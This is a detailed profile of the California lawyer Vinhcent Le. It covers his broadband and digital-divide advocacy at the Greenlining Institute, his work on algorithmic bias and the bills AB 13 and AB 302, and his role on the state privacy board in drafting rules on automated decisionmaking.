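# Vinhcent Le: Technology Equity Lawyer and Founding Member of California's Privacy Board

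## Who is Vinhcent Le, and how did he come to technology policy?

Vinhcent Le is a California lawyer who works on how technology and the laws governing it affect low-income people and communities of color. He joined the Greenlining Institute, a research and advocacy group in Oakland, as a fellow in 2016 and spent most of his first years there working on internet access. In February 2021 the institute published a report he co-wrote on biased algorithms. A month later the Speaker of the State Assembly appointed him to the first board of California's new privacy agency, where he served until around the start of 2025. He is now vice president of AI policy at the nonprofit TechEquity, according to *Vinhcent Le*, a profile from the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists.

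All of this work uses two older terms, redlining and the digital divide. Redlining means denying people loans or other services because of the racial or ethnic makeup of their neighborhood. American lenders and government bodies did it deliberately for much of the twentieth century, and it has been illegal for decades. The digital divide is the gap between people who have affordable internet access and devices and people who do not. Le's early work depends on the claim that internet companies today neglect the same neighborhoods that banks once avoided.

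The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA) is the state's main consumer privacy law. In November 2020, voters approved Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), which expanded the CCPA and created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). The agency, which now also calls itself CalPrivacy, writes and enforces rules under the CCPA. Some of those rules cover automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), meaning software that makes or shapes decisions about people, though there was a long dispute over how much software the term should include.

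### Education and early jobs

Le has a bachelor's degree in political science from the University of California, San Diego, and a law degree from UC Irvine. He started at the Greenlining Institute in 2016, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *California Officials Announce Board Member Appointees to the California Privacy Protection Agency*. He joined the California bar in 2017, according to the California Chamber of Commerce's notice *California Officials Announce Appointments to California Privacy Protection Agency Board*. If both dates are right, he joined the institute before he was licensed to practice law.

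Earlier he had clerked at the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals, which hears disputes over Medicare claims, the Small Business Administration, and a public defender's office. Accounts differ only on which public defender's office it was. *California Officials Announce California Privacy Protection Agency Board Appointments* (2021), from the California Attorney General's Office, names the Orange County Public Defender. Perkins Coie does too, but the firm was summarizing that announcement and may have copied it. *Vinhcent Le*, an author biography from Governing, names the Federal Public Defender, which is a different employer. He may have worked at both. Biographies like these usually start from what the person supplies, so neither account is clearly more reliable.

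### The Greenlining Institute

Greenlining takes its name from the reverse of redlining, and the Greenlining Institute (2026) describes its goals as racial, economic and climate equity. Much of its work on phones and internet service goes through the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. The Commission makes policy in formal proceedings, in which it issues questions or draft rules, companies and advocacy groups file comments and replies, and the commissioners vote. A nonprofit that contributes usefully can recover its costs. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Granting Compensation to the Greenlining Institute for Substantial Contribution* (2015), for example, awarded the institute $33,575 for its part in a 2014 ruling on telephone subsidies. So Greenlining was already established in this area when Le arrived.

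Only some of Le's job titles can be dated. He was signing filings as legal counsel by April 2018, was technology equity legal counsel in 2020, and signed a September 2021 filing as just "legal counsel". IAPP lists his position before TechEquity as senior legal counsel. Greenlining's website lists him as interim director of economic equity, including on the page for his February 2021 report on algorithms. Since he was still signing as counsel seven months after that report, the website probably shows a title he received later, after September 2021.

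When the state announced his appointment to the privacy board, a press release from the California Attorney General's Office credited his work with helping to secure broadband funding, modernize the LifeLine phone subsidy and create a laptop program for low-income students. The Commission's files allow a rough check of all three claims.

### Money for broadband

The California Advanced Services Fund pays for broadband in places the market serves badly. A 2017 law, AB 1665, added a $20 million "Adoption Account" to the fund, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution T-17732* (2021). The money was to help people get online through things like digital literacy classes and public access, and the Commission had to write rules for it by the summer of 2018.

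Le worked on those rules with Ashley Salas of The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a ratepayer group. *Reply Comments of the Utility Reform Network, and the Greenlining Institute* (Le and Salas, 2018) focuses mostly on data. The state's broadband map left out areas where one company had 80% of the market or where fewer than three companies competed, which were likely to have high prices and low uptake. The map also averaged over whole census tracts. Le and Salas wanted figures for each census block, because in a tract average a few well-off blocks could hide a poor neighborhood next door and keep it from getting a grant.

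They also asked for three-year grants instead of the twelve months (plus a six-month start-up phase) that staff had proposed. They argued that a one-year grant would end long before anyone could measure its effect, because federal adoption data came out nine to twelve months late. They opposed letting grantees charge families 15% of the price of a device, or $37.50 on a $250 computer, because they thought it would shut out some of the people the program was for.

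The Commission's proposed decision accepted part of this, as Le and Salas (2018) show in their second round of comments, *Opening Comments of the Utility Reform Network, and the Greenlining Institute*. The draft did not require applicants to guarantee that participants would buy home internet, a requirement the two had opposed. Staff would have to work out baseline adoption rates, but only down to the county level. The draft rejected surveys of participants before and after each project as possibly too expensive. Le and Salas answered that a standard questionnaire filled in during class would cost little. They also noted that the federal data came in bands 20 points wide, so an area at 61% adoption looked the same as one near 80%.

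It's hard to tell how much of the overlap Le and Salas caused, because other parties had asked for several of the same things, and the draft neither listed Greenlining as a participant nor cited the joint filing. Le and Salas complained about these omissions in a footnote but noted that the draft adopted many of their recommendations. The Commission issued its rules that June. Three years later, its draft resolution for one batch of projects forecast 3,634 new broadband subscriptions and digital literacy training for 2,436 people.

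In November 2018 the pair filed again, this time on the fund's much larger construction grant program (Le and Salas (2018), in *Opening Comments of the Utility Reform Network and the Greenlining Institute*). The Commission adopted revised rules that December and approved 11 grants worth $24.8 million in the 2019 cycle, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (2020). These figures show the program's size, but it would be a stretch to credit Le with securing the money.

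In a more combative article, listed in the Benton Institute's *Vinhcent Le*, Le argued that broadband providers had used California's 2012 deregulation to raise prices and avoid oversight. He opposed AB 1366, a bill to extend the policy for another decade.

### LifeLine

According to the California Public Utilities Commission, California LifeLine gives low-income households a fixed discount on home phone service, cell service or a bundle of voice and broadband. The state program depends on a federal program with nearly the same name, Lifeline.

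In September 2018, Greenlining, TURN and the Center for Accessible Technology filed joint comments on a set of LifeLine pilot projects. Le's name is on the cover, below that of Paul Goodman, then Greenlining's interim director for telecommunications and technology. The groups complained that only 41% of 4.1 million eligible households were enrolled. That beat the national average of just over 25%, but it left out more than two million households in a program with a $389 million budget. The groups proposed a target of 70%, the rate that the state's food aid program reported. To reach it, they recommended outreach to particular groups, such as foster youth, veterans and people with limited English. They also wanted to speed up enrollment with a shared eligibility database that could approve people on the spot and software to read their documents automatically.

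Le took the subject to Washington the following spring. On April 18, 2019, he was one of nine people who held six meetings at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), according to a letter to the agency from Free Press (2019), the advocacy group leading the delegation. The FCC had extended Lifeline to broadband in 2016, but in 2017 it proposed to reverse parts of that change, cap the budget and drop large classes of providers. Le told FCC staff that California had been building on the 2016 order, and planning to give students mobile hotspots, when the new proposals caused confusion. He asked the FCC to return to the 2016 order and restore a special designation for companies offering subsidized broadband. He also cited his experience with young people in Greenlining's fellowship program, some of whom had tried to apply to college without internet at home.

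Of the three credits, this one has the weakest support. The state's announcement doesn't tie the "modernized" program to a particular decision, and the filings show what Le and his allies asked for but not whether they got it.

### Laptops for students

The laptop program is better documented. When schools closed in March 2020, the Commission asked how it could use the Adoption Account, whose rules Le had worked on two years before. Among the sixteen parties that responded, Greenlining proposed using the money to supplement existing efforts to connect students, and the California Department of Education offered to distribute devices to the schools that needed them most. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution T-17697* (2020) set aside up to $5 million for such efforts. It also waived several of the account's usual limits so that the state could cover the full cost of a device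 instead of 85% and pay in advance. The resolution cites Greenlining's comments but does not mention Le. The state probably meant this program when it credited him, though the distribution plan came from the Department of Education.

The money went to 12 school districts, where about 80% of students qualified for free or reduced-price lunch. They bought about 16,000 computers and at least 633 hotspots, according to the district-by-district figures in the California Department of Education's *Final Report for the California Public Utilities Commission*. (The printed total of 13,616 computers leaves out the 2,361 bought by Brawley, the first district in the table. The split between computers and hotspots is also slightly off, because the department counted mixed orders as computers and left one district's 500 hotspots out of the hotspot total.) The superintendent of Chatom Union, a small rural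 district, said teachers had been sending home paper packets until the laptops came.

The department had estimated that about 203,000 students lacked a device, and the program reached at most about 8% of them. The telecom writer Steve Blum had guessed in *CPUC antes up $5 million for student hotspots and laptops* that the money would fill about a tenth of the gap (Blum, 2020). He also pointed out that state law barred the account from paying for internet service, which limited how useful a hotspot was to a family without a data plan.

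### Redlining and the broadband map

Le's best-known work on access from this period is *On the Wrong Side of the Digital Divide*, a short report he wrote with Gissela Moya, a Greenlining fellow. Published by the Greenlining Institute in June 2020, it presents interviews with six residents of Fresno and Oakland. One was a 16-year-old learning web design who struggled to do her assignments on a phone, according to the Greenlining Institute's *New Report Looks at Life on the Wrong Side*. Le and Moya wanted the state to require every internet provider to offer low-income households a 50 Mbps plan for $10 a month. They also called for a statewide fiber network and more competition, and backed two bills then in the legislature, AB 3079 and SB 1130.

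Some of the statistics can't be right as printed. According to the text, Latino households are about one third as likely as White households to have home internet, but a graphic shows them as 21% less likely. The text also states that the richest households are 16 times as likely as the poorest to be online, which would mean at most about 6% of the poorest had a connection. Most likely these ratios described who *lacks* internet and were reversed in the writing.

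The report's central claim is that a current map of poor internet access around Oakland closely resembles the official redlining maps of the 1930s. But the current map colors a neighborhood red for a mix of slow speeds, low adoption and high cost relative to income. A poor neighborhood would score badly on cost relative to income even if companies offered it the same service as everyone else. So the map shows that disadvantage has persisted in the same places, but it is much weaker evidence that internet providers are choosing to avoid them.

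In its *Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2021), the California Public Utilities Commission nevertheless opened an investigation into whether providers were refusing to serve certain neighborhoods, and asked for comments on three studies, including Greenlining's. A University of Southern California study of Los Angeles County gave more direct evidence of what companies did. It found that network upgrades had favored richer areas and that low-income Black communities had fared especially badly. The investigation then seems to have slowed. The Commission's *Broadband Infrastructure Deployment Proceeding* page, with news up to April 2022, still had no date for a proposed decision on redlining.

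Funding for construction came faster. In July 2021 the governor signed SB 156, which ordered a state-owned "middle-mile" network (the trunk lines that local providers connect to) and assigned $2 billion to connecting homes. That September Le, Martin and Messac (2021), in *Joint Opening Comments of the #OaklandUndivided Coalition and the Greenlining Institute*, asked the Commission to run the new fiber through Oakland's poorer flatlands and to give top priority to a route along Interstate 880. They argued that commercial providers rarely build in such neighborhoods because those companies want their investment back in three to five years. They also asked the Commission to weigh affordability using measures from a separate proceeding, in which Le (2019) had been the only counsel listed on *Opening Comments of the Greenlining Institute*. The cover of the 2021 filing lists Le as counsel, but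 Patrick Messac signed for the coalition, and the choice of routes drew on the coalition's consultations with city staff and engineers.

In 2020 Greenlining and the City of Oakland also set up Town Link, which paired local organizations with residents who needed devices, training or a cheaper internet plan. Le later reported survey results from the program. Only 58% of households with incomes of $20,000 or less had internet at home, and among respondents below that income who were online, only 55% had a low-cost plan. The second figure suggests that many people don't use cheap plans even when they exist, which raises doubts about the $10 plan he had proposed in 2020. Le had blamed poor marketing and slow speeds for this in his 2020 report, and by the time of Town Link he was recommending that cities recruit libraries, food programs and other groups that residents already trusted to help people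 sign up.

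## What did he argue about biased algorithms, and what did he propose?

In February 2021, Le and Gissela Moya, his co-author on the digital divide report, published the Greenlining Institute's *Algorithmic Bias Explained*, a primer for advocates and policymakers. It covers software that sorts résumés, prices loans, screens tenants and decides who gets public benefits. They define algorithmic bias as unfair or arbitrary disadvantage to a group caused by an algorithm's decisions. They argue that it usually comes from ordinary design choices and seldom from deliberate discrimination by programmers. For instance, if a company measures productivity by hours worked, its software will give lower scores to women who do more of the childcare, even if it has no data on sex.

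### The loan example

Le usually illustrates algorithmic bias with a bank loan. If a bank spent years charging unfairly high interest in a mostly Black ZIP code, a model trained on the bank's past loan records would learn that people there pay more and would keep charging them more. This can happen even if the model has no data on race, because the ZIP code acts as a proxy for it. In an interview with the advocacy group MediaJustice, Le described a model that compares an applicant with thousands of similar borrowers to predict whether the applicant will default. The bank then uses that prediction to approve or refuse the loan.

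Le tends to conflate two ways that algorithms can perpetuate redlining. A model trained on bankers' past decisions copies their prejudices. A model trained on who actually repaid doesn't copy those decisions, but redlining can still affect its predictions. Le described one way this happens on a podcast from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Redlining cut neighborhoods off from credit and wealth for decades, and software now treats their poverty as a reason not to invest, so residents are refused again because the model predicts they will default. This kind of bias is harder to fix because the prediction might be accurate. Le and Moya similarly concede that income and arrest data can be correct and still carry the effects of past discrimination.

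The 2021 report's evidence from real lending is weaker than it first looks. It cites a UC Berkeley study to show that mortgage lenders overcharge Black and Latino borrowers by $765 million a year compared with equally qualified White borrowers. But slides that Le helped present eleven months later give the same study's figure as $250 million to $500 million. The study also found that online lenders overcharged these borrowers less than traditional lenders did. An endnote in the report mentions a rival paper that attributes the gap to rebates and other pricing options. And the Berkeley researchers suspected that lenders were charging more where they had few competitors or where customers were unlikely to shop around. That would be a pricing strategy, which is a different problem from a model learning old prejudices.

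### Health care, risk scores and Michigan

The report's health-care example comes from a 2019 study in *Science* by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. To find patients who needed extra care, a hospital system ranked them by their predicted treatment costs. White patients typically use more health care than Black patients, so their predicted costs were higher. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same help. Le and Moya give no figure for the gap.

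They blame the hospital system. They write that the tool predicted cost without bias, and the developer said that using this prediction alone to measure need went against the tool's design and training. In the MediaJustice interview, Le blamed the algorithm. The difference matters for policy because, if the hospital was at fault, testing the software before sale could easily miss the problem, and someone would have to test it again in use.

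In his MediaJustice interview, Le gave a criminal justice example that does not appear in the report. He said a risk score used across the country falsely labeled Black and Hispanic people as high-risk much more often than white people. He added that the score was right 65% of the time, compared with 67% for a group of random people. The two-point gap is too small to show that people judge risk better, but it makes the software hard to defend on grounds of accuracy.

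His description fits COMPAS, a scoring tool that California's prisons use. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023) quotes an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Black defendants were 77% more likely to be rated a higher risk for future violent crime, and 45% more likely for crime of any kind. These results support the part of Le's claim about race, at least for Black defendants, but have no bearing on his 65% and 67% figures.

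Le and Moya admit that some of the worst failures in their report weren't clearly cases of bias. Michigan's unemployment system accused more than 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, and only 8% of the charges that people appealed held up. The report's heading describes this as 40,000 people "wrongly accused", while a newspaper headline in Le's later slides gives 20,000 false accusations. Le and Moya had no evidence that the system made more mistakes about one race or sex than another. They used the case to argue for a right to understand and contest automated decisions.

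### Three remedies

Le and Moya's first remedy is transparency and accountability. An employer can lie about why he rejected every Black applicant, and a court may struggle to prove otherwise. Software leaves better evidence, because a court that can see the algorithm, its training data and the outcome it was built to predict or maximize can work out what drove a decision. They wanted laws requiring companies and public agencies to assess a system's likely effects, along with outside audits and penalties for bias. After Chicago made ride-hailing companies publish their fares, for example, researchers used the data to show that Uber and Lyft charged more for trips to neighborhoods with large non-White populations.

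The second is the race-aware algorithm, one built or tested with data on race so that disparities can be found and reduced. Many companies leave race out to avoid lawsuits. Le and Moya think this does little good, because software can pick up race from ZIP codes or browsing history, and stripping out every such stand-in makes its predictions worse. Their example is college admissions. High school grades and test scores predict college performance less well for Black students than for White students. In one experiment, an algorithm that could adjust for this admitted twice as many Black students as a race-blind one, with no drop in the class's predicted grades. (The grades were predictions, so this was not a trial with real students.)

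The third, algorithmic greenlining, means using algorithms to direct investment and opportunity to underserved communities. A 2012 state law that Greenlining had campaigned for reserved a quarter of the money in California's greenhouse gas fund for disadvantaged communities. The state built CalEnviroScreen to decide which places qualified. It scores about 8,000 census tracts on factors such as air pollution, asthma, poverty and unemployment. By 2021 more than $3 billion had gone to disadvantaged communities.

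Le told EFF that, with CalEnviroScreen, the state decided who got funding by using the kinds of data that banks use to turn people down. The tool doesn't use race in its scores, so his best example of an algorithm that helps communities of color avoids the legal risk of his second remedy.

### The objection to using race

American law generally treats a decision based on race as discrimination, even if the aim is to make up for past harm. Le raised this objection himself on the EFF podcast, saying that giving "brown people" a bonus to offset redlining would be illegal, and that nobody knows how to calculate the right bonus. He pointed to *Ricci*, a Supreme Court case about a fire department that thought its promotion test was discriminatory and wanted to redo it. The Court held that redoing it to promote more people of color was discrimination. Since then, Le said, company lawyers have told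 engineers to leave such problems alone.

In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-based affirmative action in college admissions, the setting of Le and Moya's example. Le wrote Greenlining's response in a blog post. He said the ruling reinforced the habit of ignoring race in education, but that organizations could still use demographic data in automated systems, particularly to test them for bias and make them fairer.

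The post's recommendations come from *Race Aware Algorithms* (2023), a master's project by Alice Lee, then a student at UC Berkeley. Le helped recruit her, guided the research and reviewed drafts, but she states that the conclusions are hers alone. She finished the project in May 2023, before the ruling, so the response to the Court is Le's.

His reply is convincing about measuring racial disparities but less convincing about correcting them. Banks can already record the race of mortgage applicants, which lets researchers study disparities in home loans, and Le wants the same for car, personal and small business loans. But the fire department in *Ricci* got into trouble because it tried to act on a racial gap in its results. Le's post also recommends acting on such results, by having auditors compare several models and make sure companies choose the least discriminatory. In 2021, he and Moya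 had called for "safe harbors", legal protection for companies that use race data in approved ways. Without something like that, a company's lawyers could stop it from fixing a disparity that the test reveals.

### Making the case in public

Le told both interviewers that he at first believed more data would make society fairer, but changed his mind as he learned how the systems worked. As an example of how bad the data can be, he said he once looked himself up on a website that showed what data brokers had on him. They had concluded from his shopping at TJ Maxx that he was a middle-aged woman who loved antiques.

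When MediaJustice asked what people could do about algorithmic bias, Le disputed the industry's main argument. He said lobbyists had convinced many officials that bias was a minor problem companies could fix themselves, and that safeguards would cripple innovation. He replied that this argument leaves out the harm to people whom inaccurate systems misjudge. He thought the public could have both innovation and fair systems if companies and governments were required to test whether their software worked fairly and as intended.

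This is a pretty good answer to the claim that any regulation would be ruinous, since checking that a product works isn't much to ask. But Le didn't say how much testing would be enough or what it would cost. On the EFF podcast, he was more candid about another gap, admitting that nobody, himself included, had figured out how the public should take part in designing these systems.

In January 2022, he and Greenlining's president, Debra Gore-Mann, presented to the state task force studying reparations for African Americans. Their slides, *Discrimination in Technology* (Gore-Mann and Le, 2022), connect his broadband work to his work on algorithms. They start with the racial wealth gap and a map of Atlanta, where 96% of White residents but only 41% of Black residents lived in ZIP codes with same-day delivery. After several slides on internet access, they turn to lending. Federal data showed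 that lenders were 50% to 120% more likely to deny Black mortgage applicants than White applicants with the same credit score. This comparison is more direct than the disputed interest-rate figures, although lenders also consider factors other than credit scores.

Gore-Mann and Le sorted their proposals by how soon the state could act. An inventory of the high-impact systems that government already used topped the short-term list. Audits, bans on some uses, new civil rights protections and algorithmic greenlining would take longer.

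### AB 13

Greenlining had already tried to get such oversight into law by sponsoring AB 13, which in California means it backed the bill from outside the legislature while Assemblymember Ed Chau carried it. According to an early fact sheet, *Assembly Bill (AB) 13* (Chau, 2021), the bill would have required any business offering a product that used an automated decision system to test it continually for bias and assess its discriminatory effects.

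The California Chamber of Commerce organized a letter against the bill, which CDIA (2021), a trade association for consumer data companies, signed. On March 25 Chau amended the bill to cover only systems that state agencies buy, and the Chamber organized a second letter a week later. Under the new text, a company selling the state a high-risk system would have had to submit an impact assessment, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 13 (Chau)* (2021). The agency would then have reported to the California Department of Technology on how it planned to use the system.

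Le represented the Greenlining Institute publicly on the bill. The institute's June 2021 fact sheet, *Assembly Bill 13 (Chau)*, lists his name and contact details at the top, and he gave the institute's statement when the bill cleared a key committee. By the time the bill passed the Assembly, he had joined the state privacy board, and Greenlining's announcement gave both his titles. It is unclear whether he drafted any of the bill's text.

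The bill died in the Senate, where legislators stripped out its contents and used the number for something else. Le told EFF that state agencies couldn't work out how to define an automated decision system, and that public servants worried about getting in trouble if they failed to carry out their new duties. His explanation may well be right, but it omits that businesses also opposed the bill.

### AB 302 and the missing systems

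Greenlining came back in 2023 with a much smaller request. AB 302, by Assemblymember Chris Ward, dropped the impact assessments and required the Department of Technology to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies used, were developing or planned to buy. High-risk systems were those that assisted or replaced human decision-making with legal or similarly serious effects, in areas such as housing, jobs, credit, health care and criminal justice. For each one, the department had to describe the data the system used, the evidence that it worked and any safeguards against bias. The bill had no registered opposition and passed the Assembly 79 to 0. The governor signed it on October 13, 2023.

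Le's own role in AB 302 is harder to establish. His name isn't on Greenlining's supporting statement in the Senate analysis. Committee staff did cite *Algorithmic Bias Explained*, crediting Le but not Moya, for a case in Detroit, where officials used a property-market algorithm to justify withholding redevelopment money from the city's poorest and Blackest neighborhoods. The bill also provided for the inventory he had been asking for. His influence on it is therefore plausible, but most of the evidence is for Greenlining's role.

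For the first inventory, the California Department of Technology contacted 204 agencies, and none of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system, according to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). This was hard to believe because California had both kinds of system that the California Senate Judiciary Committee had given as likely examples before the bill passed, those that predict reoffending and those that determine eligibility for public benefits. Its prisons used COMPAS to predict reoffending. Its unemployment agency had paused benefits for 1.1 million people over the 2020 holidays after software gave them fraud scores, and about 600,000 of those claims turned out to be legitimate, CalMatters (2025) reported. The state's chief technology officer told CalMatters that his department relied on agencies to report accurately and left them to interpret the law.

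Angel Lin, a fellow at Greenlining, disputed the result on the institute's behalf, citing COMPAS and the unemployment software. Le had left the institute by then. Lin slightly overstated her case when she wrote that the state still hadn't created the inventory, since it had published an empty one. But she was right about the missing systems, as the state's next report confirmed.

In June 2026 the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six systems in use. Three, including COMPAS, belong to the prison system. California State University has two, one that watches students during online exams and one that flags essays as possibly written by AI. The sixth is the unemployment agency's fraud detector. Some had been running for years. The department said it had questioned agencies more closely this time, according to KPBS's *California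 admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

The entries contain details that the public could use. One of the prison tools scores people from 1 to 5 on their risk of reoffending, and anyone with a 5 is barred from two reentry programs. Prisoners must appeal an automated score to the county that reported their criminal record, because the prison system can't change the score. But none of the six entries gives error rates by race, which is the test Le considers essential. The unemployment agency says it reviews its system internally and would investigate any bias it detected, but it doesn't give the results.

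Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, researchers at UCLA and Georgetown, think the law was bound to disappoint. In a CalMatters guest commentary, *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), they point out that agencies still decide what to report and face no penalty for leaving things out. They name two systems missing from the list, one that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people and one that predicts the health risks of Medi-Cal patients. They also object to transparency as a strategy, because it accepts that the state will use these systems and then builds a bureaucracy around them. Le could reply that California has barely started, since he had treated an inventory as the first step toward testing and penalties, and AB 302 requires neither.

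The reporting requirement expires on January 1, 2029. SB 719, which would extend it to 2032, passed the state Senate in January 2026, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 719*.

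## What did he do on California's privacy board?

The governor appoints two of the five members of the California Privacy Protection Agency's board, including the chair. The attorney general, the leader of the state Senate and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Assembly Speaker Anthony Rendon picked Le for the first board, which the California Attorney General's Office announced on March 17, 2021. The other members were Jennifer Urban, a UC Berkeley law professor who became chair; Chris Thompson, who handled government relations for the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics; Angela Sierra, a veteran of the state Department of Justice; and Lydia de la Torre, who taught privacy law at Santa Clara University. The post appears to have been part-time, since the governor's appointees got $100 a day. Le kept his job at Greenlining, although de la Torre left her law firm to serve.

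Le wanted to bring "a race equity lens" to the position and hoped the agency's leadership would reflect that focus, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Board Poised to Tackle Tech Equity* (2021). Within months, in September 2021, the board hired Ashkan Soltani, a technologist who had helped design the state's privacy laws, as executive director. The vote was 3 to 2, with Le, Urban and Sierra in favor, according to the October minutes of the California Privacy Protection Agency (2021).

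### The subcommittees

At the board's first meeting, in June 2021, Le and Thompson took on Public Awareness and Guidance. Their job was to warn consumers about privacy risks and explain people's rights and companies' duties, according to Nielsen Merksamer's *The California Privacy Protection Agency Board Held Its First Meeting. What's Next?* The agency had almost no staff, and Le recalled in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2024) that he, Thompson and Soltani had sent scripts to NPR and other radio stations themselves. By the time of that meeting, the agency had more than $13 million for publicity.

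His second assignment was more important. In September 2021, *Regulations Subcommittee* (de la Torre and Urban, 2021) proposed that Le and de la Torre handle the new rules that Proposition 24 required on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments, automated decisions and the agency's own power to audit companies. In a risk assessment, a business documents the privacy risks of a planned use of personal information and the safeguards against them. Under the law, these assessments are meant to restrict or stop uses whose privacy risks outweigh their benefits. For automated decisions, the agency had to write rules on how people could opt out and learn the logic behind a decision.

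The advisory subcommittee could draft and recommend rules, but only the full board could adopt them. California's open-meeting law stops a majority of the board from working on a text in private, but the subcommittee's two members could meet every week and draft with staff. While they were working on a text, the other three board members could not give staff their own comments on it between meetings. Le therefore had more influence over the early drafts than one vote in five suggests, though he shared it with de la Torre, who ended up opposing much of the result.

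In October 2021 Le reported that he and de la Torre wanted a hearing with outside experts because the field was so new. They wanted advice on how to define automated decisionmaking and how to fit California's rules with those of other states and countries. The board was still divided on both questions in 2024. The original plan was to publish proposed rules that winter, before the legal deadline of July 1, 2022, but the subcommittee's drafts on audits and risk assessments didn't reach the full board until September 2023. He and de la Torre still had the assignment that December.

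### Three drafts at three stages

On September 8, 2023, the board discussed the first two drafts and took the one on cybersecurity audits away from the subcommittee so that every member could send comments to staff. By the board's December 8 meeting, the audit draft was with staff, and the risk-assessment draft was still with Le and de la Torre, who had revised it. The draft on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) was a staff text that the subcommittee had not adopted, as de la Torre explained in the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2023). She and Le had worked on the subject with staff for about two years, but the ADMT draft should not be treated as Le's. He has a better claim to the one on risk assessments.

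In December Le asked which companies should have to do cybersecurity audits. He suggested sending the draft forward and letting staff change the size thresholds once economists had worked out the effects. Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, had only rough estimates that between 20,000 and 30,000 California businesses had at least $25 million in revenue, and that raising the threshold to $50 million would cut the number to between 10,000 and 20,000. Doubling the thresholds for how much personal information a company handled made almost no difference. The board told staff to start the paperwork on audits and to revise the other two drafts.

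### The hiring score

Revised drafts on risk assessments and ADMT came back to the board on March 8, 2024. The board had to decide whether staff could start preparing them for formal rulemaking, the legally required process of publishing proposed rules, taking public comment and then adopting them. The board would have to vote again before the public comment period could open.

Staff had narrowed the definition of ADMT to software that made a decision, replaced a human decision or "substantially facilitated" one, meaning that the software's output was a key factor in the human's decision. A company using such a tool for a significant decision in an area such as hiring, lending, housing or health care would have to notify people beforehand, let them opt out (with some exceptions) and explain afterward how it had used the tool on them.

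Le said he was "a little unhappy" with some of the changes and called the phrase "substantially facilitate" a potential loophole. One of the staff's own examples, a score used in hiring, shows why. If a manager made the final choice but followed the score nine times out of ten, the employer could still claim that the score was only one factor in her decision. If that claim held, the tool would fall outside the rules, and applicants would not get the notice that would let them dispute it.

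Le suggested, as a rule of thumb, that if four-fifths of a company's decisions matched the software's output, that would be a signal that the software was substantially facilitating them. The idea is sensible because it relies on what the company does, not how it describes itself, but it would need work. If 100 people apply for five jobs, and the manager hires five people while the software recommends five others, the two disagree about every hire but still match on 90% of the decisions, because they both rejected the other 90 people. Counting only the people hired would fix this example, but a high match could still mean only that the manager and the software both picked people with good résumés.

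Several public commenters shared his worry. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports said similar wording had hampered compliance with New York City's law on AI bias. A speaker for the California Nurses Association said that hospitals call their algorithms advisory, but that many nurses risk discipline if they don't follow them. A speaker from TechEquity, where Le now works, also objected to the phrase.

Le didn't think the loophole was a reason to hold up the draft. He wanted the public to suggest better wording during formal rulemaking. Soltani had warned earlier in the meeting that major changes could add about four months for a new economic analysis, and Le had said the idea "terrifies me".

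### Was the draft too broad?

Alastair Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for California's privacy law and later joined the board, thought the definition was too broad. He argued that people everywhere look at software before they decide something, so a rule covering any output that was a "key factor" would cover practically all software. Almost every business under the law would then have to do risk assessments, including small ones using off-the-shelf programs.

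Mactaggart preferred Colorado's approach, which lets a company refuse an opt-out if a human is involved in the decision. Under California's draft, a loan officer who relied on a software recommendation would still be using ADMT, and the bank would need an exception to refuse the opt-out. Mactaggart thought it was "crazy" to cover everything and then carve out exceptions.

Le replied that the definition had little effect by itself, because most of the duties applied only to significant decisions. The exceptions were also large. A company could refuse an opt-out if it let people appeal to a qualified human with the power to overturn the decision. For hiring and some other uses, it could refuse if it had tested the tool for accuracy and discrimination. Le expected most companies to offer appeals. (The transcript credits part of this argument to Mactaggart, but it answers Mactaggart's objection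 and continues Le's previous remarks, so the speaker was almost certainly Le.)

Le thought this made California's draft quite similar to Colorado's law. He was mostly right about significant decisions, where the main difference was whether the human had to hear an appeal or only take part somewhere in the process. But the draft also covered profiling for behavioral advertising and the use of personal information to train some kinds of AI, and neither the appeal exception nor the testing exception applied to those uses. De la Torre pointed out that Colorado's rules didn't go that far.

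Their deeper disagreement was about what counts as privacy. Mactaggart accepted that a fairer society was a good goal, but said that the law was about privacy and that people could already see and correct the information companies held on them. Le said that using someone's data to make an inaccurate or biased decision about them was itself a privacy harm. He mentioned California's racial wealth gap and said people trying to move up economically felt that these systems were biased against them. He had made the same case at Greenlining and was now applying it to privacy law.

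The statute directs the agency to write opt-out rules for automated decisionmaking, including profiling, which supports Le. But the part on risk assessments concerns businesses whose use of data poses a significant risk to consumers' privacy or security, so Mactaggart had a stronger case there. Le answered on practical grounds that banks and insurers already assessed the risks of their models, and that the rules would put less regulated financial technology companies on the same footing.

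Le also had a tactical reason for starting with a broad draft. He said industry takes part in public comment far more than anyone else, so companies would quickly tell the agency where a broad rule went too far. If the board started with a narrow rule, few groups would have the resources to argue for expanding it, and expanding it would raise the estimated costs. Soltani had said earlier in the meeting that about 90% of past comments came from lobbying and advocacy groups, many of them from industry. Le added that he had spent three years asking industry for a better definition and had rarely received any proposed wording.

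The plan's drawback was that a broad draft gives opponents more to attack. Le accepted some narrowing immediately. The draft covered decisions about "access to" things like housing and credit, and Mactaggart asked whether that could include seeing an advertisement. Le agreed that the phrase might be too broad.

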